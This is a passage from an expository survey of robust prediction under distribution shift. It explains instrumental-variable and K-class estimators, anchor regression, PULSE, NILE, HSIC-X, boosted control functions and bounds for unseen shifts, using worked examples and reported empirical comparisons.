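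Most of the differences were small, and the larger ones tended to favour the new method. This is roughly what one would expect from a method that gives up some accuracy in ordinary conditions for protection in bad ones. However, the experiment is a limited test of the guarantee, because more than half of the new environments in the full-data analysis were outside the protected set, by the team's approximate classification.

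## How robust are instrumental-variable and K-class estimators as predictors?

Economists use instrumental variables to measure causal effects despite hidden confounding. The resulting coefficients also give forecasts whose risk stays constant however far the instrument moves the covariates. These forecasts are less accurate than least squares under small shifts, and they can be very unreliable when the instrument has little effect on the covariates. K-class estimators lie between least squares and instrumental variables, and each one is the minimax predictor for shifts up to a particular size.

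### From an instrument to a coefficient

At the kiosk, football matches raise both the price and sales, but we can still estimate the effect of price with an instrument. Suppose the wholesaler's delivery charge is high on a random half of days, and the owner adds 20 cents to the price on those days. The charge is a valid instrument because it is unrelated to football and can affect sales only through the price, since customers never see it. If the kiosk sells 10 fewer ice creams on high-charge days, the estimated effect of price is −10/0.20 = −50 ice creams per dollar, which is the true coefficient. Regressing sales on temperature and price by least squares gives about −33 in the same data.

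Two-stage least squares extends this calculation to several instruments and covariates. The first stage regresses each covariate on the instruments. The second stage regresses the outcome on the fitted values from the first, which contain only the variation that the instruments account for. Londschien (2025), in *A statistician's guide to weak-instrument-robust inference in instrumental variables regression*, compares this variation to the random assignment of treatment in a trial. The method needs at least as many instruments as confounded covariates. Its coefficients minimise the part of the squared error that the instruments explain.

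### The K-class in terms of γ

Henri Theil introduced the K-class in 1958, and A. L. Nagar studied its bias in 1959. For a forecast error R = Y − bᵀX, the estimator with setting κ minimises

(1 − κ)E[R²] + κE[(explained part of R)²].

Setting κ = 0 gives least squares and κ = 1 gives two-stage least squares. To compare this with anchor regression, split E[R²] into its explained and unexplained parts. The explained part then has a total weight of (1 − κ) + κ = 1, and the unexplained part has a weight of 1 − κ. Dividing by 1 − κ does not change which b is best, and leaves

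**E[(unexplained part)²] + 1/(1 − κ) × E[(explained part)²].**

This is the anchor regression objective with γ = 1/(1 − κ). In the earlier confounded model, where A moves X up or down by 1 and the causal coefficient is 1, the correspondence looks like this:

| κ | γ | Coefficient on X | Largest shift it protects against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (least squares) | 1 | 1.67 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.50 | 1.4 |
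| 0.8 | 5 | 1.29 | 2.2 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 1.09 | 4.5 |
| 1 (two-stage least squares) | ∞ | 1 | Unlimited |

Values of κ above 1 move the coefficients past two-stage least squares, away from ordinary least squares. They put a negative weight on the part of the residuals that the instruments don't explain, so they correspond to no positive γ in anchor regression. Londschien says that Rothenhäusler and colleagues did not know of the K-class when they proposed anchor regression.

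### The theorem, and predictors that use exogenous variables

For any fixed κ from 0 up to but not including 1, Jakobsen and Peters (2022), in *Distributional robustness of K-class estimators and the PULSE*, proved that the K-class coefficients have the smallest worst-case risk over interventions that replace the exogenous variables A with v, where v is uncorrelated with the noise and

**E[vvᵀ] ⪯ E[AAᵀ]/(1 − κ).**

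If the predictor uses only X, this result is the anchor regression theorem in different notation. It is new in letting the predictor also use some of the exogenous variables, which economists call included exogenous variables. In the kiosk example, temperature is such a variable, because it affects price and sales but neither affects it. The proof still works because the forecast error is still the sum of a term linear in A and a term linear in the noise.

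When the kiosk's model includes temperature and uses the delivery charge as the instrument, κ = 0.8 gives coefficients of (5.5, −40) instead of the causal (6, −50). The two errors again cancel in a heatwave, and they do so at every κ because temperature is uncorrelated with the delivery charge. The choice of κ affects only how well the forecast withstands a change in the charge.

Including an exogenous variable can greatly improve a forecast, but it also changes which shifts the guarantee covers. If the forecaster in the confounded model knows A for each new case, the best forecast is 2X − A, whose risk is 3 for any shift in A, compared with 5 for the causal coefficient. But if something other than A moves X by u, the risk of 2X − A rises to 3 + u², because the forecaster has subtracted the wrong amount. Anchor regression leaves A out of the predictor, so its forecast does not require knowing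 the source of the shift.

### Moderate shifts

Two-stage least squares does poorly under moderate shifts because it ignores what X reveals about the confounder. Jakobsen and Peters illustrate this with a causal coefficient of 1, where the noise terms in X and Y have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5. For a shift of x in the instrument, their equations give these risks:

| Estimator | Coefficient | Risk | Risk at x = 2 |
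|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1.25 | 0.81 + 0.06x² | 1.06 |
| K-class, κ = 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.91 + 0.01x² | 0.95 |
| Two-stage least squares | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |

The middle estimator is the best of the three for shifts between about 1.4 and 3. It had the lowest risk at x = 2 in all 50 simulated samples of 2,000 cases. The range of shifts over which it was best varied from 1.27–2.15 in one sample to 1.46–5.54 in another. With 50 cases, the median width of this range was about half what the theory gives for unlimited data.

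### Weak instruments

These comparisons assume that the instrument has a substantial effect on the covariates. With one instrument and one covariate, the two-stage coefficient is a ratio whose denominator is the estimated effect of the instrument on the covariate. If A moved X by only 0.1 in the confounded model, the estimate of that effect from 100 cases would have a standard error of 0.14, so it would have the wrong sign in about a quarter of samples. In other samples the estimate would be close to zero, which would make the coefficient very large.

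In the standard case with normal noise and equal numbers of instruments and covariates, the two-stage coefficient has no finite mean or variance. The predictor's risk, averaged over possible training samples, is therefore infinite even if nothing shifts, although the same estimator would protect against any shift if the data were unlimited. Adding weak instruments makes the first stage overfit, which pulls the coefficients back towards least squares.

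A common check is the F-statistic of the first-stage regression, which compares the variation the instruments explain with the noise. Analysts usually want it to exceed 10. In a 1997 paper, Douglas Staiger and James Stock showed that, with one instrument and one covariate, a value above 10 keeps the bias to about 10% of the least-squares bias and the coverage of nominal 95% intervals at 85% or more. In the example, the expected F-statistic is only 1.5, and reaching 10 would take about 1,800 cases.

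A weak instrument also matters for anchor regression, even with unlimited data. Since A moves X by only 0.1, setting γ = 5 protects against shifts in X of up to 0.22. Protection up to √5, or 2.24, requires γ = 500. This corresponds to κ = 0.998, which is almost two-stage least squares. Yang and colleagues attribute the large coefficient errors of anchor regression in their comparison to this kind of weakness.

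Londschien advises against using the F-statistic to decide whether to trust ordinary confidence intervals and recommends tests that are valid at any instrument strength. The oldest is the Anderson–Rubin test from 1949. It computes the residuals for a candidate set of coefficients and tests whether the instruments explain any of the variation in them. This avoids dividing by an uncertain first-stage estimate. The candidates that pass form a confidence set, which can be unbounded if the instruments are very weak.

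A narrow confidence set can be a sign of misspecification, because the test also checks the rest of the model. When there are more instruments than covariates, slight misspecification narrows the set and severe misspecification leaves it empty. *Inference of high-dimensional weak instrumental variable regression models without ridge-regularization* (2025) develops tests for many weak instruments, because it is unclear how the older robust tests behave when the number of instruments grows in proportion to the number of cases.

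These tests concern β, but a forecaster can also use them to bound how much a shift could increase the risk. If the confidence interval for a single coefficient runs from 0.5 to 1.5 and contains the true value, a predictor that uses 1.3 has a coefficient error of at most 0.8. The risk then grows by at most 0.64t² when the covariate shifts by t.

### PULSE

Jakobsen and Peters use such a test to choose κ. Their estimator is called PULSE, for "p-uncorrelated least squares estimator". Among all coefficients whose residuals pass a test of being uncorrelated with the exogenous variables, it picks those with the smallest squared error in the training data. The set of passing coefficients can have an awkward shape, but they prove that the solution is a K-class estimator whenever two-stage least squares passes comfortably. The procedure is:

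1. Test the two-stage coefficients. The test statistic is the number of cases times the share of the squared error that the exogenous variables explain. If these coefficients fail, which can happen only with more instruments than covariates, warn that the model may be wrong and use another estimator.
2. Test the least-squares coefficients. If they pass, return them, with a warning that the instruments may be weak.
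3. Otherwise, raise κ from 0 until the p-value reaches the chosen level, usually 5%. The statistic never rises as κ increases, so a binary search finds this point quickly.

In the confounded model, the exogenous variable explains 12% of the squared error of least squares. A 5% test with one instrument rejects when the statistic exceeds 3.84. If the sample averages matched their true values, PULSE would give these results:

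| Cases | κ | Coefficient | Largest shift it protects against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 1.67 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 0.68 | 1.39 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.92 | 1.13 | 3.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.98 | 1.04 | 6.7 |

PULSE approaches the causal coefficient as the sample grows, which is desirable for estimating β. For forecasters, however, this makes the amount of protection depend on the sample size rather than on the size of the shift they expect. The robustness theorem also does not strictly apply, since it covers only a fixed κ.

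### Where PULSE wins and loses

The simulations mainly compared PULSE with Fuller estimators, K-class estimators from 1977 that use a slightly smaller κ than the maximum-likelihood version to keep the variance finite. PULSE often had a lower mean squared coefficient error than both the Fuller estimators and two-stage least squares when there was one covariate, 50 to 150 cases, an F-statistic below 10 and a noise correlation of at most 0.2. Its estimates were more biased but varied much less. Ordinary least squares did even better in these settings, and PULSE outperformed it only when confounding was strong.

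PULSE's advantage over Fuller estimators mostly disappeared with stronger confounding. In simulations with two covariates and 5,000 random sets of instrument effects per setting, PULSE had a lower total squared coefficient error than the Fuller(4) estimator in 87–92% of systems with weak confounding (0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1). The share fell to 20–28% at a confounding strength of 0.5 and to 13–16% at 0.8.

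On real data, PULSE often returned the least-squares estimate. It did so in every model of the effect of education on wages in two well-known American data sets, one with 329,509 men and the other with 3,010. Jakobsen and Peters note that this could mean either that confounding is weak or that the test cannot detect it. The second explanation seems quite possible for the smaller data set, which David Card took from a national survey of young men. In Londschien's analysis of that data set, an extra year of education raises log wages by an estimated 0.073 with least squares and 0.145 with two-stage least squares.

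A third data set covers 64 former colonies and uses the death rates of early European settlers as an instrument for protection against expropriation. The estimated effect of protection on log GDP per person was 0.52 with least squares, 0.66 with PULSE, 0.86 with Fuller(4) and 0.94 with two-stage least squares. To imitate a shift, the team removed the countries with the most extreme death rates, fitted each model to the rest, and predicted the removed countries. These are some of the squared errors:

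| Countries removed | Least squares | PULSE | Fuller(4) | Two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.86 | 2.04 |
| 12 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 1.03 |
| 20 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| 32 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.99 |

The pattern roughly fits the theory. Least squares is best when the test set has few countries, and the intermediate estimators are usually better when it has many. But removing extreme countries also weakens the instrument in the training data. With between 14 and 24 countries removed, the statistical test no longer rejected least squares, so PULSE gave no extra protection. Fuller(4) did better than PULSE in five of those six cases. The evidence is limited because all the splits reuse the same 64 countries. In 1,000 splits that instead held out a random tenth of the countries, least squares had the lowest error in 66% and two-stage least squares in only 6%.

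### When the instrument is invalid

An instrument is invalid if it affects the outcome other than through the covariates, or if it is related to the hidden confounder. Suppose the instrument A in the confounded model also adds 0.5A directly to the outcome. A one-unit increase in A then raises Y by 1.5 and X by 1, so two-stage least squares converges to 1.5 instead of the causal coefficient of 1. A weak instrument magnifies this bias. A direct effect of 0.05 adds 0.05 to the estimated coefficient if a one-unit increase in A raises X by 1, but adds 0.5 if it raises X by 0.1.

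However, the "wrong" coefficient predicts better when A shifts. Its risk stays at 3.5 no matter how far A shifts, because the forecast moves by the same amount as the outcome. The causal coefficient misses the direct effect, and its risk is 5 + 0.25t² when A shifts by t. The anchor theorem already allowed for invalid instruments, and Jakobsen and Peters show that their theorem also holds when the analyst omits a cause of the outcome. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025) applies anchor regression to hospital data for this robustness and makes no causal claims.

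The predictive guarantee requires A to be exogenous and the system to be linear. If the wholesaler raised the delivery charge on match days, the charge would partly stand in for football in the training data, and the coefficients would be wrong for a change in the charge alone. The guarantee also fails if the owner stops passing the charge on to customers, because that changes an equation, not just the value of A.

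Too few instruments likewise prevent causal estimation but not prediction. Many different coefficients then make the error uncorrelated with the instruments, and anchor regression with a very large γ picks those with the smallest squared error, as Berarducci and colleagues show for a two-valued anchor. Jakobsen and Peters describe a system where an instrument moves X₁, X₁ causes Y, Y causes X₂, and a hidden variable confounds X₁ and Y. If every effect and noise variance is 1, any two coefficients that add up to 1 make the error uncorrelated with the instrument. The pair (1/3, 2/3) has the lowest risk, 0.67 for any shift in the instrument, compared with 2 for the causal coefficients (1, 0). Most of its weight is on X₂, an effect of Y, so disturbing X₂ directly by v adds 0.44v² to the risk.

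## Can robustness survive hidden confounding in nonlinear models?

A predictor can keep a worst-case guarantee in a nonlinear system with a hidden confounder, but the analyst has to assume more than in a linear system, because linear models have two properties that nonlinear models generally lack. A straight line fitted to one range of temperatures also gives the forecast at every other temperature. If the errors of a linear forecast are uncorrelated with the instrument, their distribution also stays the same however far the instrument shifts.

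### Zero average error is not enough

Gnecco, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Boosted Control Functions*, show how a nonlinear forecast can pass the usual instrumental-variable check and still fail. Let

X = A + η  
Y = η + ε,

where η and ε are independent and uniform between −1 and 1. X has no effect on Y, so the causal function is zero, with a risk of 2/3. In training, A is −1 in 5/12 of cases, 1 in another 5/12, and 0 in the remaining sixth.

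One possible forecast is X − 1 when X is positive and X + 1 when X is negative. If A is 1 or −1, this forecast equals η. If A is 0, it is too low by 1 half the time and too high by 1 the other half. The average error is therefore zero at every value of A, and the training risk is 1/2, lower than the causal function's. But in an environment where A is always 0, the forecast's risk is 4/3.

A test of whether the errors are independent of A would reject this forecast, because the errors are more spread out when A is 0. If the training data had contained only A = −1 and A = 1, the errors would have been independent of A, and the forecast would have passed that test too.

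### What the analyst must know

Christiansen and colleagues worked out when the training distribution is enough to find a predictor whose worst-case risk is as close to the minimum as desired. In their model, Y = f(X) + ξ, and shifts act on the covariates or on A. They give these sufficient conditions:

| Where the shift acts | Covariates stay in the training range | Covariates leave the training range |
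|---|---|---|
| On the covariates | The training data determine f on that range | The same, plus a rule for how f continues beyond the range |
| On A | The training data determine f on that range and the effect of A on X | The same, plus a rule for how f continues beyond the range |

For shifts on the covariates, the possible interventions must also either all preserve the confounding or include one that removes it. These conditions are not always necessary; for example, anchor regression does not need to determine f when everything is linear.

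No guarantee is possible without a rule for extrapolation. Suppose f can be any continuous function and the interventions reach outside the training range. Christiansen and colleagues proved that, for any predictor and any number c, some system fits the training distribution perfectly but gives that predictor a worst-case risk at least c above the lowest achievable. For example, on a day hotter than any on record, the kiosk's sales might be very high, or close to zero because everyone stays indoors.

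The problem remains even when f is linear if the effect of A on X can be any continuous function. When A takes values outside its training range, the analyst can't tell how far X will move, and every predictor other than f can do arbitrarily badly. Christiansen and colleagues conclude that anchor regression cannot be expected to work in nonlinear models without strong restrictions.

A limit on the slope of f gives a weaker guarantee. Suppose we know that sales never change by more than 8 ice creams per degree, and we restrict the forecast in the same way. One degree past the hottest recorded day, the forecast and the causal function can each have moved by 8 in opposite directions, so they differ by at most 16. This adds at most 256 to the kiosk's risk of 400. Five degrees past the hottest day, the added risk is at most 6,400. For a slope limit K and a distance δ from the training range, the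 added risk is at most 4K²δ² if no confounding remains. If some interventions leave the confounding in place but at least one removes it, the bound on the added worst-case risk grows by 4Kδ times the standard deviation of ξ.

### NILE: continuing in a straight line

Christiansen and colleagues' own method, NILE (Nonlinear Intervention-robust Linear Extrapolator), assumes that f is smooth within the training range and continues as a straight line beyond it. For one covariate and one instrument, it works as follows:

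1. Build f from splines, which are smooth curves made of short polynomial pieces. Beyond each end of the data, continue f with the slope it has there.
2. Build equally many spline functions of A, because each unknown coefficient needs its own instrument.
3. Minimise the squared error, plus λ times the part of it that the functions of A explain, plus a penalty on curvature.
4. Raise λ from zero until a test no longer finds a relation between the errors and A. PULSE chooses κ in the same way.

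The team proved that the method finds the minimax predictor as the sample grows, if the splines can represent f and at least one intervention removes the confounding. The proof treats the spline range and penalty settings as fixed, but in practice the method chooses them from the data.

The main simulation used 100 random causal functions, fitted each from 200 cases with 50 splines, and then set X to values well outside the training range. Without confounding, λ averaged 0.015, and NILE was indistinguishable from a spline regression that ignored A. As confounding increased, λ averaged 2.4 and then 5.1, and NILE had a lower worst-case risk than the spline regression under strong interventions. An existing nonparametric instrumental-variable method did slightly better than NILE inside the training range but worse outside it. All 100 causal functions were straight outside the range of most of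 the data, as NILE assumes, so the simulation doesn't test how NILE performs when that assumption is false.

NILE also had the lowest error in a separate comparison within the training range, so its advantage doesn't come from extrapolation alone. But the computation becomes burdensome with even a few covariates.

### Independent errors instead of uncorrelated ones

Two-stage least squares needs the instrument to change the average of the covariates. Saengkyongam, Henckel and colleagues (2022), in *Exploiting Independent Instruments*, use other changes as well, by requiring the errors to be fully independent of the instrument. The next model adapts one of their examples:

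X = A·H + ε_X  
Y = X + H + ε_Y

H and the noise terms are independent standard normal variables, and the instrument A is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability. A changes how strongly H affects X, but the average of X is zero at every value of A. The average of Y − bX is therefore also zero at every value of A for any b, so every coefficient satisfies the usual condition.

The spread of the errors does distinguish them. The error is

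Y − bX = (1 + (1 − b)A)H + (1 − b)ε_X + ε_Y,

so its variance at a given value of A is (1 + (1 − b)A)² + (1 − b)² + 1.

| Coefficient b | Error variance at A = 0 | At A = 1 | At A = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (causal) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.375 (least squares) | 2.14 | 1.53 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 14 |

Only the causal coefficient gives errors with the same variance at all three values of A. If A could only be 0 or 1, a coefficient of 3 would pass too, since the errors would have the same distribution at both values. Independence is a stronger requirement than zero correlation, but may still not single out one function.

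The independence condition can also make up for having too few instruments. A yes-or-no instrument provides only two conditions on the average error, too few to determine the three coefficients of a cubic. Saengkyongam and colleagues give an example in which the independence condition determines all three.

The HSIC-X method uses the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which measures whether cases with similar instrument values also tend to have similar prediction errors. With suitable settings, HSIC is zero only if the instruments and errors are independent. HSIC-X adjusts the predictor by gradient descent to minimize HSIC, so the predictor can be a neural network. Because gradient descent can end at a poor solution, HSIC-X starts from the least-squares fit and restarts from random parameters if a test still detects dependence.

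In the main simulation, with 1,000 cases and ten repetitions per setting, the instrument always changed the variance of X and sometimes its average. When it changed only the variance, two-stage least squares did worse than ordinary least squares, while HSIC-X did much better than both. This order held at every instrument strength when the function was nonlinear and the instrument was yes-or-no. HSIC-X also had lower errors than two neural-network methods that rely only on average errors.

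The team then returned to David Card's data on education and wages, using whether a man grew up near a four-year college as the instrument.

| Method | Effect of a year of education on log wages | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.072 | 0.065 to 0.079 |
| Two-stage least squares | 0.142 | 0.050 to 0.273 |
| HSIC-X | 0.160 | 0.097 to 0.208 |

The HSIC-X interval is narrower and excludes the least-squares estimate. But if wages vary more near colleges for other reasons, the errors are not independent of the instrument even at the true coefficient. The narrow interval could then be misleading, as with the Anderson–Rubin test.

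Saengkyongam and colleagues proved that a predictor whose errors are independent of A has the same risk under any new distribution of A within the training range. Many functions may satisfy this condition. The one with the smallest training risk is minimax if, roughly, some intervention on A removes the confounding from the covariates that A affects without changing the range of the covariates. A variant of HSIC-X searches for this function by adding the ordinary prediction error to its objective.

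They tested the variant on a system with two covariates, each confounded by its own hidden variable, where A affects only X₁. The causal function has a risk of 2. X₂ is the sum of its confounder and noise of equal variance, so adding X₂/2 to the causal function predicts part of the confounder's effect and lowers the risk to 1.5 under any intervention on A. In the simulation, the variant was much more stable than least squares and anchor regression, and it predicted better than the causal function when interventions were weak.

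### Control functions

A control function separates the confounding from the causal effect by including an estimate of it in the regression. Suppose

X = MA + η  
Y = f(X) + ξ,

where A is independent of η and ξ. The analyst first regresses X on A and keeps the residual, η. Once η is known, all remaining variation in X comes from A, which is unrelated to ξ. Therefore

**E[Y | X, η] = f(X) + E[ξ | η].**

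The last term is the control function. The analyst fits Y as a function of X plus a function of η, and uses only the function of X as the estimate of f. Economists developed the nonlinear version in the 1990s.

For example, let X = A + H + ε_X and Y = X² + 2H + ε_Y, where A, H, ε_X and ε_Y are standard normal. The first stage gives η = H + ε_X, and the best estimate of ξ from η is η. The second regression therefore gives X² + η, and the analyst keeps X². An ordinary regression of Y on X would give X² + 0.67X.

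This works only if A moves the covariates in as many independent directions as there are covariates. Gnecco and colleagues show what happens otherwise:

X₁ = A + η₁  
X₂ = A + η₂  
Y = X₁ + η₁ + ε

The second regression gives X₁ + η₁. Since X₁ − X₂ = η₁ − η₂, this equals 2X₁ − X₂ + η₂, so no amount of data can show whether the causal function is X₁ or 2X₁ − X₂.

### The boosted control function

Gnecco and colleagues' boosted control function gives a robust forecast even when the data cannot determine f. In the example, its five steps are:

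1. Regress each covariate on A to estimate M. Both coefficients are 1.
2. Take the residuals η₁ and η₂, and find the combinations of covariates that A does not move. Here the only one is X₁ − X₂.
3. Fit Y as a function of the covariates plus a function of the residuals. Suppose this gives X₁ and η₁.
4. Predict the function of the residuals from the combinations that A does not move. If η₁ and η₂ are independent, normal and equally variable, the best prediction of η₁ is (X₁ − X₂)/2.
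5. Add this prediction to the function of the covariates, which gives 1.5X₁ − 0.5X₂.

Had the third step produced 2X₁ − X₂ and η₂ instead, the fourth would have predicted η₂ as −(X₁ − X₂)/2, and the sum would have been the same. If A and all the noise terms have variance 1, the risks are:

| Forecast | Risk in training | Risk when A is set to a |
|---|---|---|
| 1.67X₁ − 0.33X₂ (least squares) | 1.33 | 1.22 + 0.11a² |
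| X₁ (causal) | 2 | 2 |
| 1.5X₁ − 0.5X₂ (boosted) | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Least squares is worse than the boosted forecast once the shift exceeds about 1.6. In a linear system like this one, anchor regression with a very large γ would give the same forecast. The new method also works for nonlinear relationships. If Y depended on X₁² instead of X₁, the forecast would be X₁² + (X₁ − X₂)/2.

Gnecco and colleagues proved that the boosted forecast's errors have the same distribution whatever the distribution of A. The proof requires that A acts linearly on X and is independent of the noise, and that the noise is additive. A may also affect the outcome directly, if the effect is linear and A moves the covariates enough to account for it. But the outcome must not influence any covariate, so the result does not cover a covariate like the wrapper count.

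The forecast is also minimax under two further conditions. The first is that the covariates stay in the training range, or that the allowed functions are determined by their values there. The second is that shifts in A can become so strong that the covariates as a whole reveal no more about the confounding than the unmoved combinations do. This holds, for example, if the noise is normal and the variance of A can grow without limit.

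The analyst must also be able to learn the boosted forecast from the training data. Gnecco and colleagues prove that this is possible for a continuous A if the functions are differentiable and the data have no gaps. If A is a category, such as a hospital, they assume a linear control function and require some covariate values to occur in more than one environment. In the example at the start of this section, training only on A = −1 and A = 1 would violate this overlap condition.

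### How the boosted forecast performed

The main simulation used ten covariates, five exogenous variables (A) and 1,000 training cases, with a random decision tree as the causal function. The team then increased the standard deviation of A up to tenfold and averaged the results over 50 repetitions. Their equations give a risk of 4.01 for the causal function. The ideal boosted forecast has an average risk of 2.01 if A moves the covariates in five of the ten directions, and 0.41 if in only one.

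The estimated forecast came close to this ideal, and its error stayed roughly constant as the shifts grew. It beat the true causal function because it also used the stable part of the confounding. Least squares did better without a shift when A moved several directions, but became much worse under strong shifts.

The method has to determine which combinations of covariates A does not move. In a separate simulation, this was much harder when some of A's effects were small, which suggests that an analyst with a weak instrument could mistake a combination that A does move for a safe one.

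Gnecco and colleagues also predicted house values in 20,640 Californian neighbourhoods from seven covariates, such as income and temperature, with latitude and longitude as A. They trained the boosted control function and least squares on some parts of the state and tested them on others, using boosted decision trees for both. The boosted control function had a lower error on three of the splits, including training in the north and testing in the south. The two methods had similar errors on the other splits and within the training regions.

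This is encouraging, but the assumption that income changes linearly with latitude and longitude seems doubtful. To avoid overfitting, the team also trained the new method's main function at half the learning rate used for least squares, which may explain some of the gain. The ties are consistent with Reddy and colleagues' description of ordinary risk minimisation as surprisingly effective under real-world shifts.

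### Noise that is not additive

The preceding methods all assume that the noise is added to f(X). *Distributional Instrumental Variable Method* (2025) drops this assumption by training a generative model of the outcome's whole distribution under an intervention, so the analyst can estimate quantiles as well as averages. The method can even use a binary instrument with several continuous covariates, if the noise enters the outcome's equation before a nonlinear function is applied.

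### Learning from changes in the outcome's equation

Instrumental variable methods need something that changes the covariates. *Outstrumental Variable Regression* (Schur, Kühne and colleagues, 2026) instead uses environments in which the confounder's effect on the outcome changes. It assumes that the covariates' causal effect on the outcome is linear and the same in every environment.

Suppose Y = βX + λH + noise, where λ differs between two environments and the average of H at X = x is x² in both. The average outcome at x is then βx + λ₁x² in one environment and βx + λ₂x² in the other. β cancels in the difference between them, (λ₁ − λ₂)x², which Schur and colleagues call the contrast. The contrast determines the size of x but not its sign, so cases with X = 2 and X = −2 have the same contrast. Within each environment they also have the same average confounding, so their average outcomes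 differ by 4β. The method generalises this comparison by regressing Y on X while adjusting for the contrast and the environment.

Nonlinearity helps here. If all the variables were normal, the average of H would be proportional to x, so the contrast would determine X completely and leave nothing to compare. The analyst can check the data for this problem. But the contrasts must also determine the confounding in a reference environment, and the analyst cannot verify that from observational data.

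In six simulated settings, the method had the lowest average coefficient error whenever there were more than 2,000 cases, including in three settings that did not impose its assumptions. The team also tested it on 160,158 views from a Chinese video platform. Half came from the platform's usual recommendations and half from videos chosen at random, but the data given to the methods did not identify which were which. Each method had to estimate the coefficients from a regression of watch time on six video attributes in other randomly chosen views. The new method's average error was 0.019, compared with 0.095 for a model with a neural-network component, 0.129 for least squares and 0.171 for anchor regression. Schur and colleagues caution that these coefficients cannot easily be interpreted as causal effects.

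β only partly protects a forecaster, because the forecast's risk still changes whenever the effect of H on the outcome changes. The method also does not cover nonlinear causal effects, which Schur and colleagues leave to future work.

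## What can be guaranteed against shifts that training data never showed?

Anchor regression, DRIG and the K-class estimators protect a forecast only against shifts in directions that varied in the training data. Increasing γ protects against larger shifts in those directions, but not against shifts in new ones. If the training towns differ in temperature but every kiosk uses the same pricing rule, none of these methods guards against a new pricing rule. The analyst can still get a weaker guarantee by assuming a limit on the size of the unknown coefficients, or by stating which mechanisms may change.

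### Many causal models fit the same data

Take the earlier example with two covariates, where β = (1, 0.5) and a hidden confounder gives the second covariate's noise a covariance of 0.3 with ξ. Suppose the training environments shift only the first covariate. Comparing them shows that its coefficient is 1. Each extra unit of the second covariate goes with a rise of 0.8 in Y, but the data cannot show how much of that is causal. All of these models imply the same means, variances and covariances in every training environment:

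| Causal coefficient of the second covariate | Covariance of its noise with ξ | Variance of ξ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 (the truth) | 0.3 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 1.55 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 4.15 |

Kostin, Gnecco and Yang proved that in their linear model, the training data determine β only along the directions in which those data shift. Anchor regression avoids this problem when new shifts stay in those directions, because all the models that fit the data then imply the same risk. If the second covariate can shift too, those models imply different risks. The researchers therefore define a predictor's worst-case risk as its highest risk across all possible shifts and all models that fit the data.

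### What an unseen shift adds

Without another assumption, this worst-case risk is infinite, because the second coefficient could be anything. The analyst has to assume an upper bound C on the length of β (the square root of the sum of its squared coefficients). The training data determine part of β, and the rest has length at most C_ker, where C_ker² is C² minus the squared length of the known part. In the example, C = √2 gives C_ker = 1, so the second coefficient lies between −1 and 1.

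Let the columns of R be the unseen directions in which a shift may occur, and let γ′ be the largest squared size of such a shift. By the earlier risk formula, a shift adds its squared size times the squared coefficient error along it. The predictor's coefficients in the unseen directions have length ‖Rᵀb‖. The true ones could have length C_ker and point the opposite way, so an unseen shift adds up to

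**γ′(C_ker + ‖Rᵀb‖)²**

to the worst-case risk under the familiar shifts. If C_ker = 1 and ‖Rᵀb‖ = 0.5, the risk grows by 2.25 for each unit of γ′. The lowest possible rate is 1, which requires Rᵀb = 0. In the example, 0.5 is the true second coefficient, but it still gets the rate of 2.25 because the analyst cannot know that it is right.

The next table keeps the first coefficient at 1 and gives the worst-case risk for several choices of the second.

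| γ′ | 0.8 (least squares) | 0.5 | 0 | Best choice | Its risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.55 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| 0.25 | 1.72 | 1.56 | 1.80 | 0.44 | 1.56 |
| 1 | 4.15 | 3.25 | 2.55 | 0 | 2.55 |
| 4 | 13.87 | 10.00 | 5.55 | 0 | 5.55 |

### Why the best predictor ignores unseen directions

Using the second covariate lowers the risk by at most 0.64, while the possible damage grows with γ′. The best weight on this covariate is exactly zero once γ′ reaches 0.8, which corresponds to a shift of about 0.9 standard deviations of the covariate's noise.

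This differs from the earlier case of a disturbed child, where some weight was worth keeping under any bounded shift because a small weight k added only k²v² to the risk. Here any weight adds to a coefficient error that may already be as large as C_ker, so even a small weight raises the risk noticeably. The larger C_ker is, the greater this increase, and the smaller the shift at which the analyst should drop the covariate.

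In this example, anchor regression gives the coefficients (1, 0.8) for every γ, the same as least squares, because the anchor never moves the second covariate. This agreement is not evidence about confounding in a covariate that no anchor acts on, though it could be mistaken for anchor stability. When the covariates' noise is correlated, the two methods can give different coefficients in the unseen directions. Both generally keep some weight there, so their risks grow faster than necessary as the unseen shifts grow. Anchor regression is close to optimal only when those shifts are very small.

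The protection can raise the risk substantially if the feared model is false. With the true coefficient of 0.5, a shift of 2 in the second covariate results in a risk of 1.27 for least squares and 2.55 for the predictor that ignores this covariate. At that shift, ignoring the covariate gives a lower risk than least squares only if its causal coefficient is below 0.3. An analyst who can run an experiment would usually do better to shift the covariate and measure its coefficient. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang suggest using the most damaging model that still fits to choose which experiment to run next.

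### Genes that nobody disturbed in training

The team first simulated 15 covariates with training shifts in six directions. When test shifts stayed within those directions, the errors of anchor regression and the new method levelled off, while the error of least squares kept rising. When test shifts included two new directions, every method's error rose, but the new method's rose much more slowly and stayed close to the theoretical minimum. The new method had an advantage here because the team gave it the true γ′.

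They then used measurements of gene activity in single human cells. Each of 28 genes served in turn as the outcome, and the three genes most correlated with it were the covariates. The training data were 10,691 undisturbed cells and 20 cells in which experimenters had suppressed one of the three covariate genes. The test cells came from the same experiment, from experiments that suppressed one of the other two genes, or from a mixture.

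When all the test cells came from the familiar experiment, anchor regression and DRIG had the lowest errors. When a third of the cells came from the unseen experiments, both did worse than least squares. The new method did best, and its lead grew as that share rose to two thirds and then to all. As the disturbances grew stronger, its error changed relatively little, while the errors of the earlier invariance methods rose significantly.

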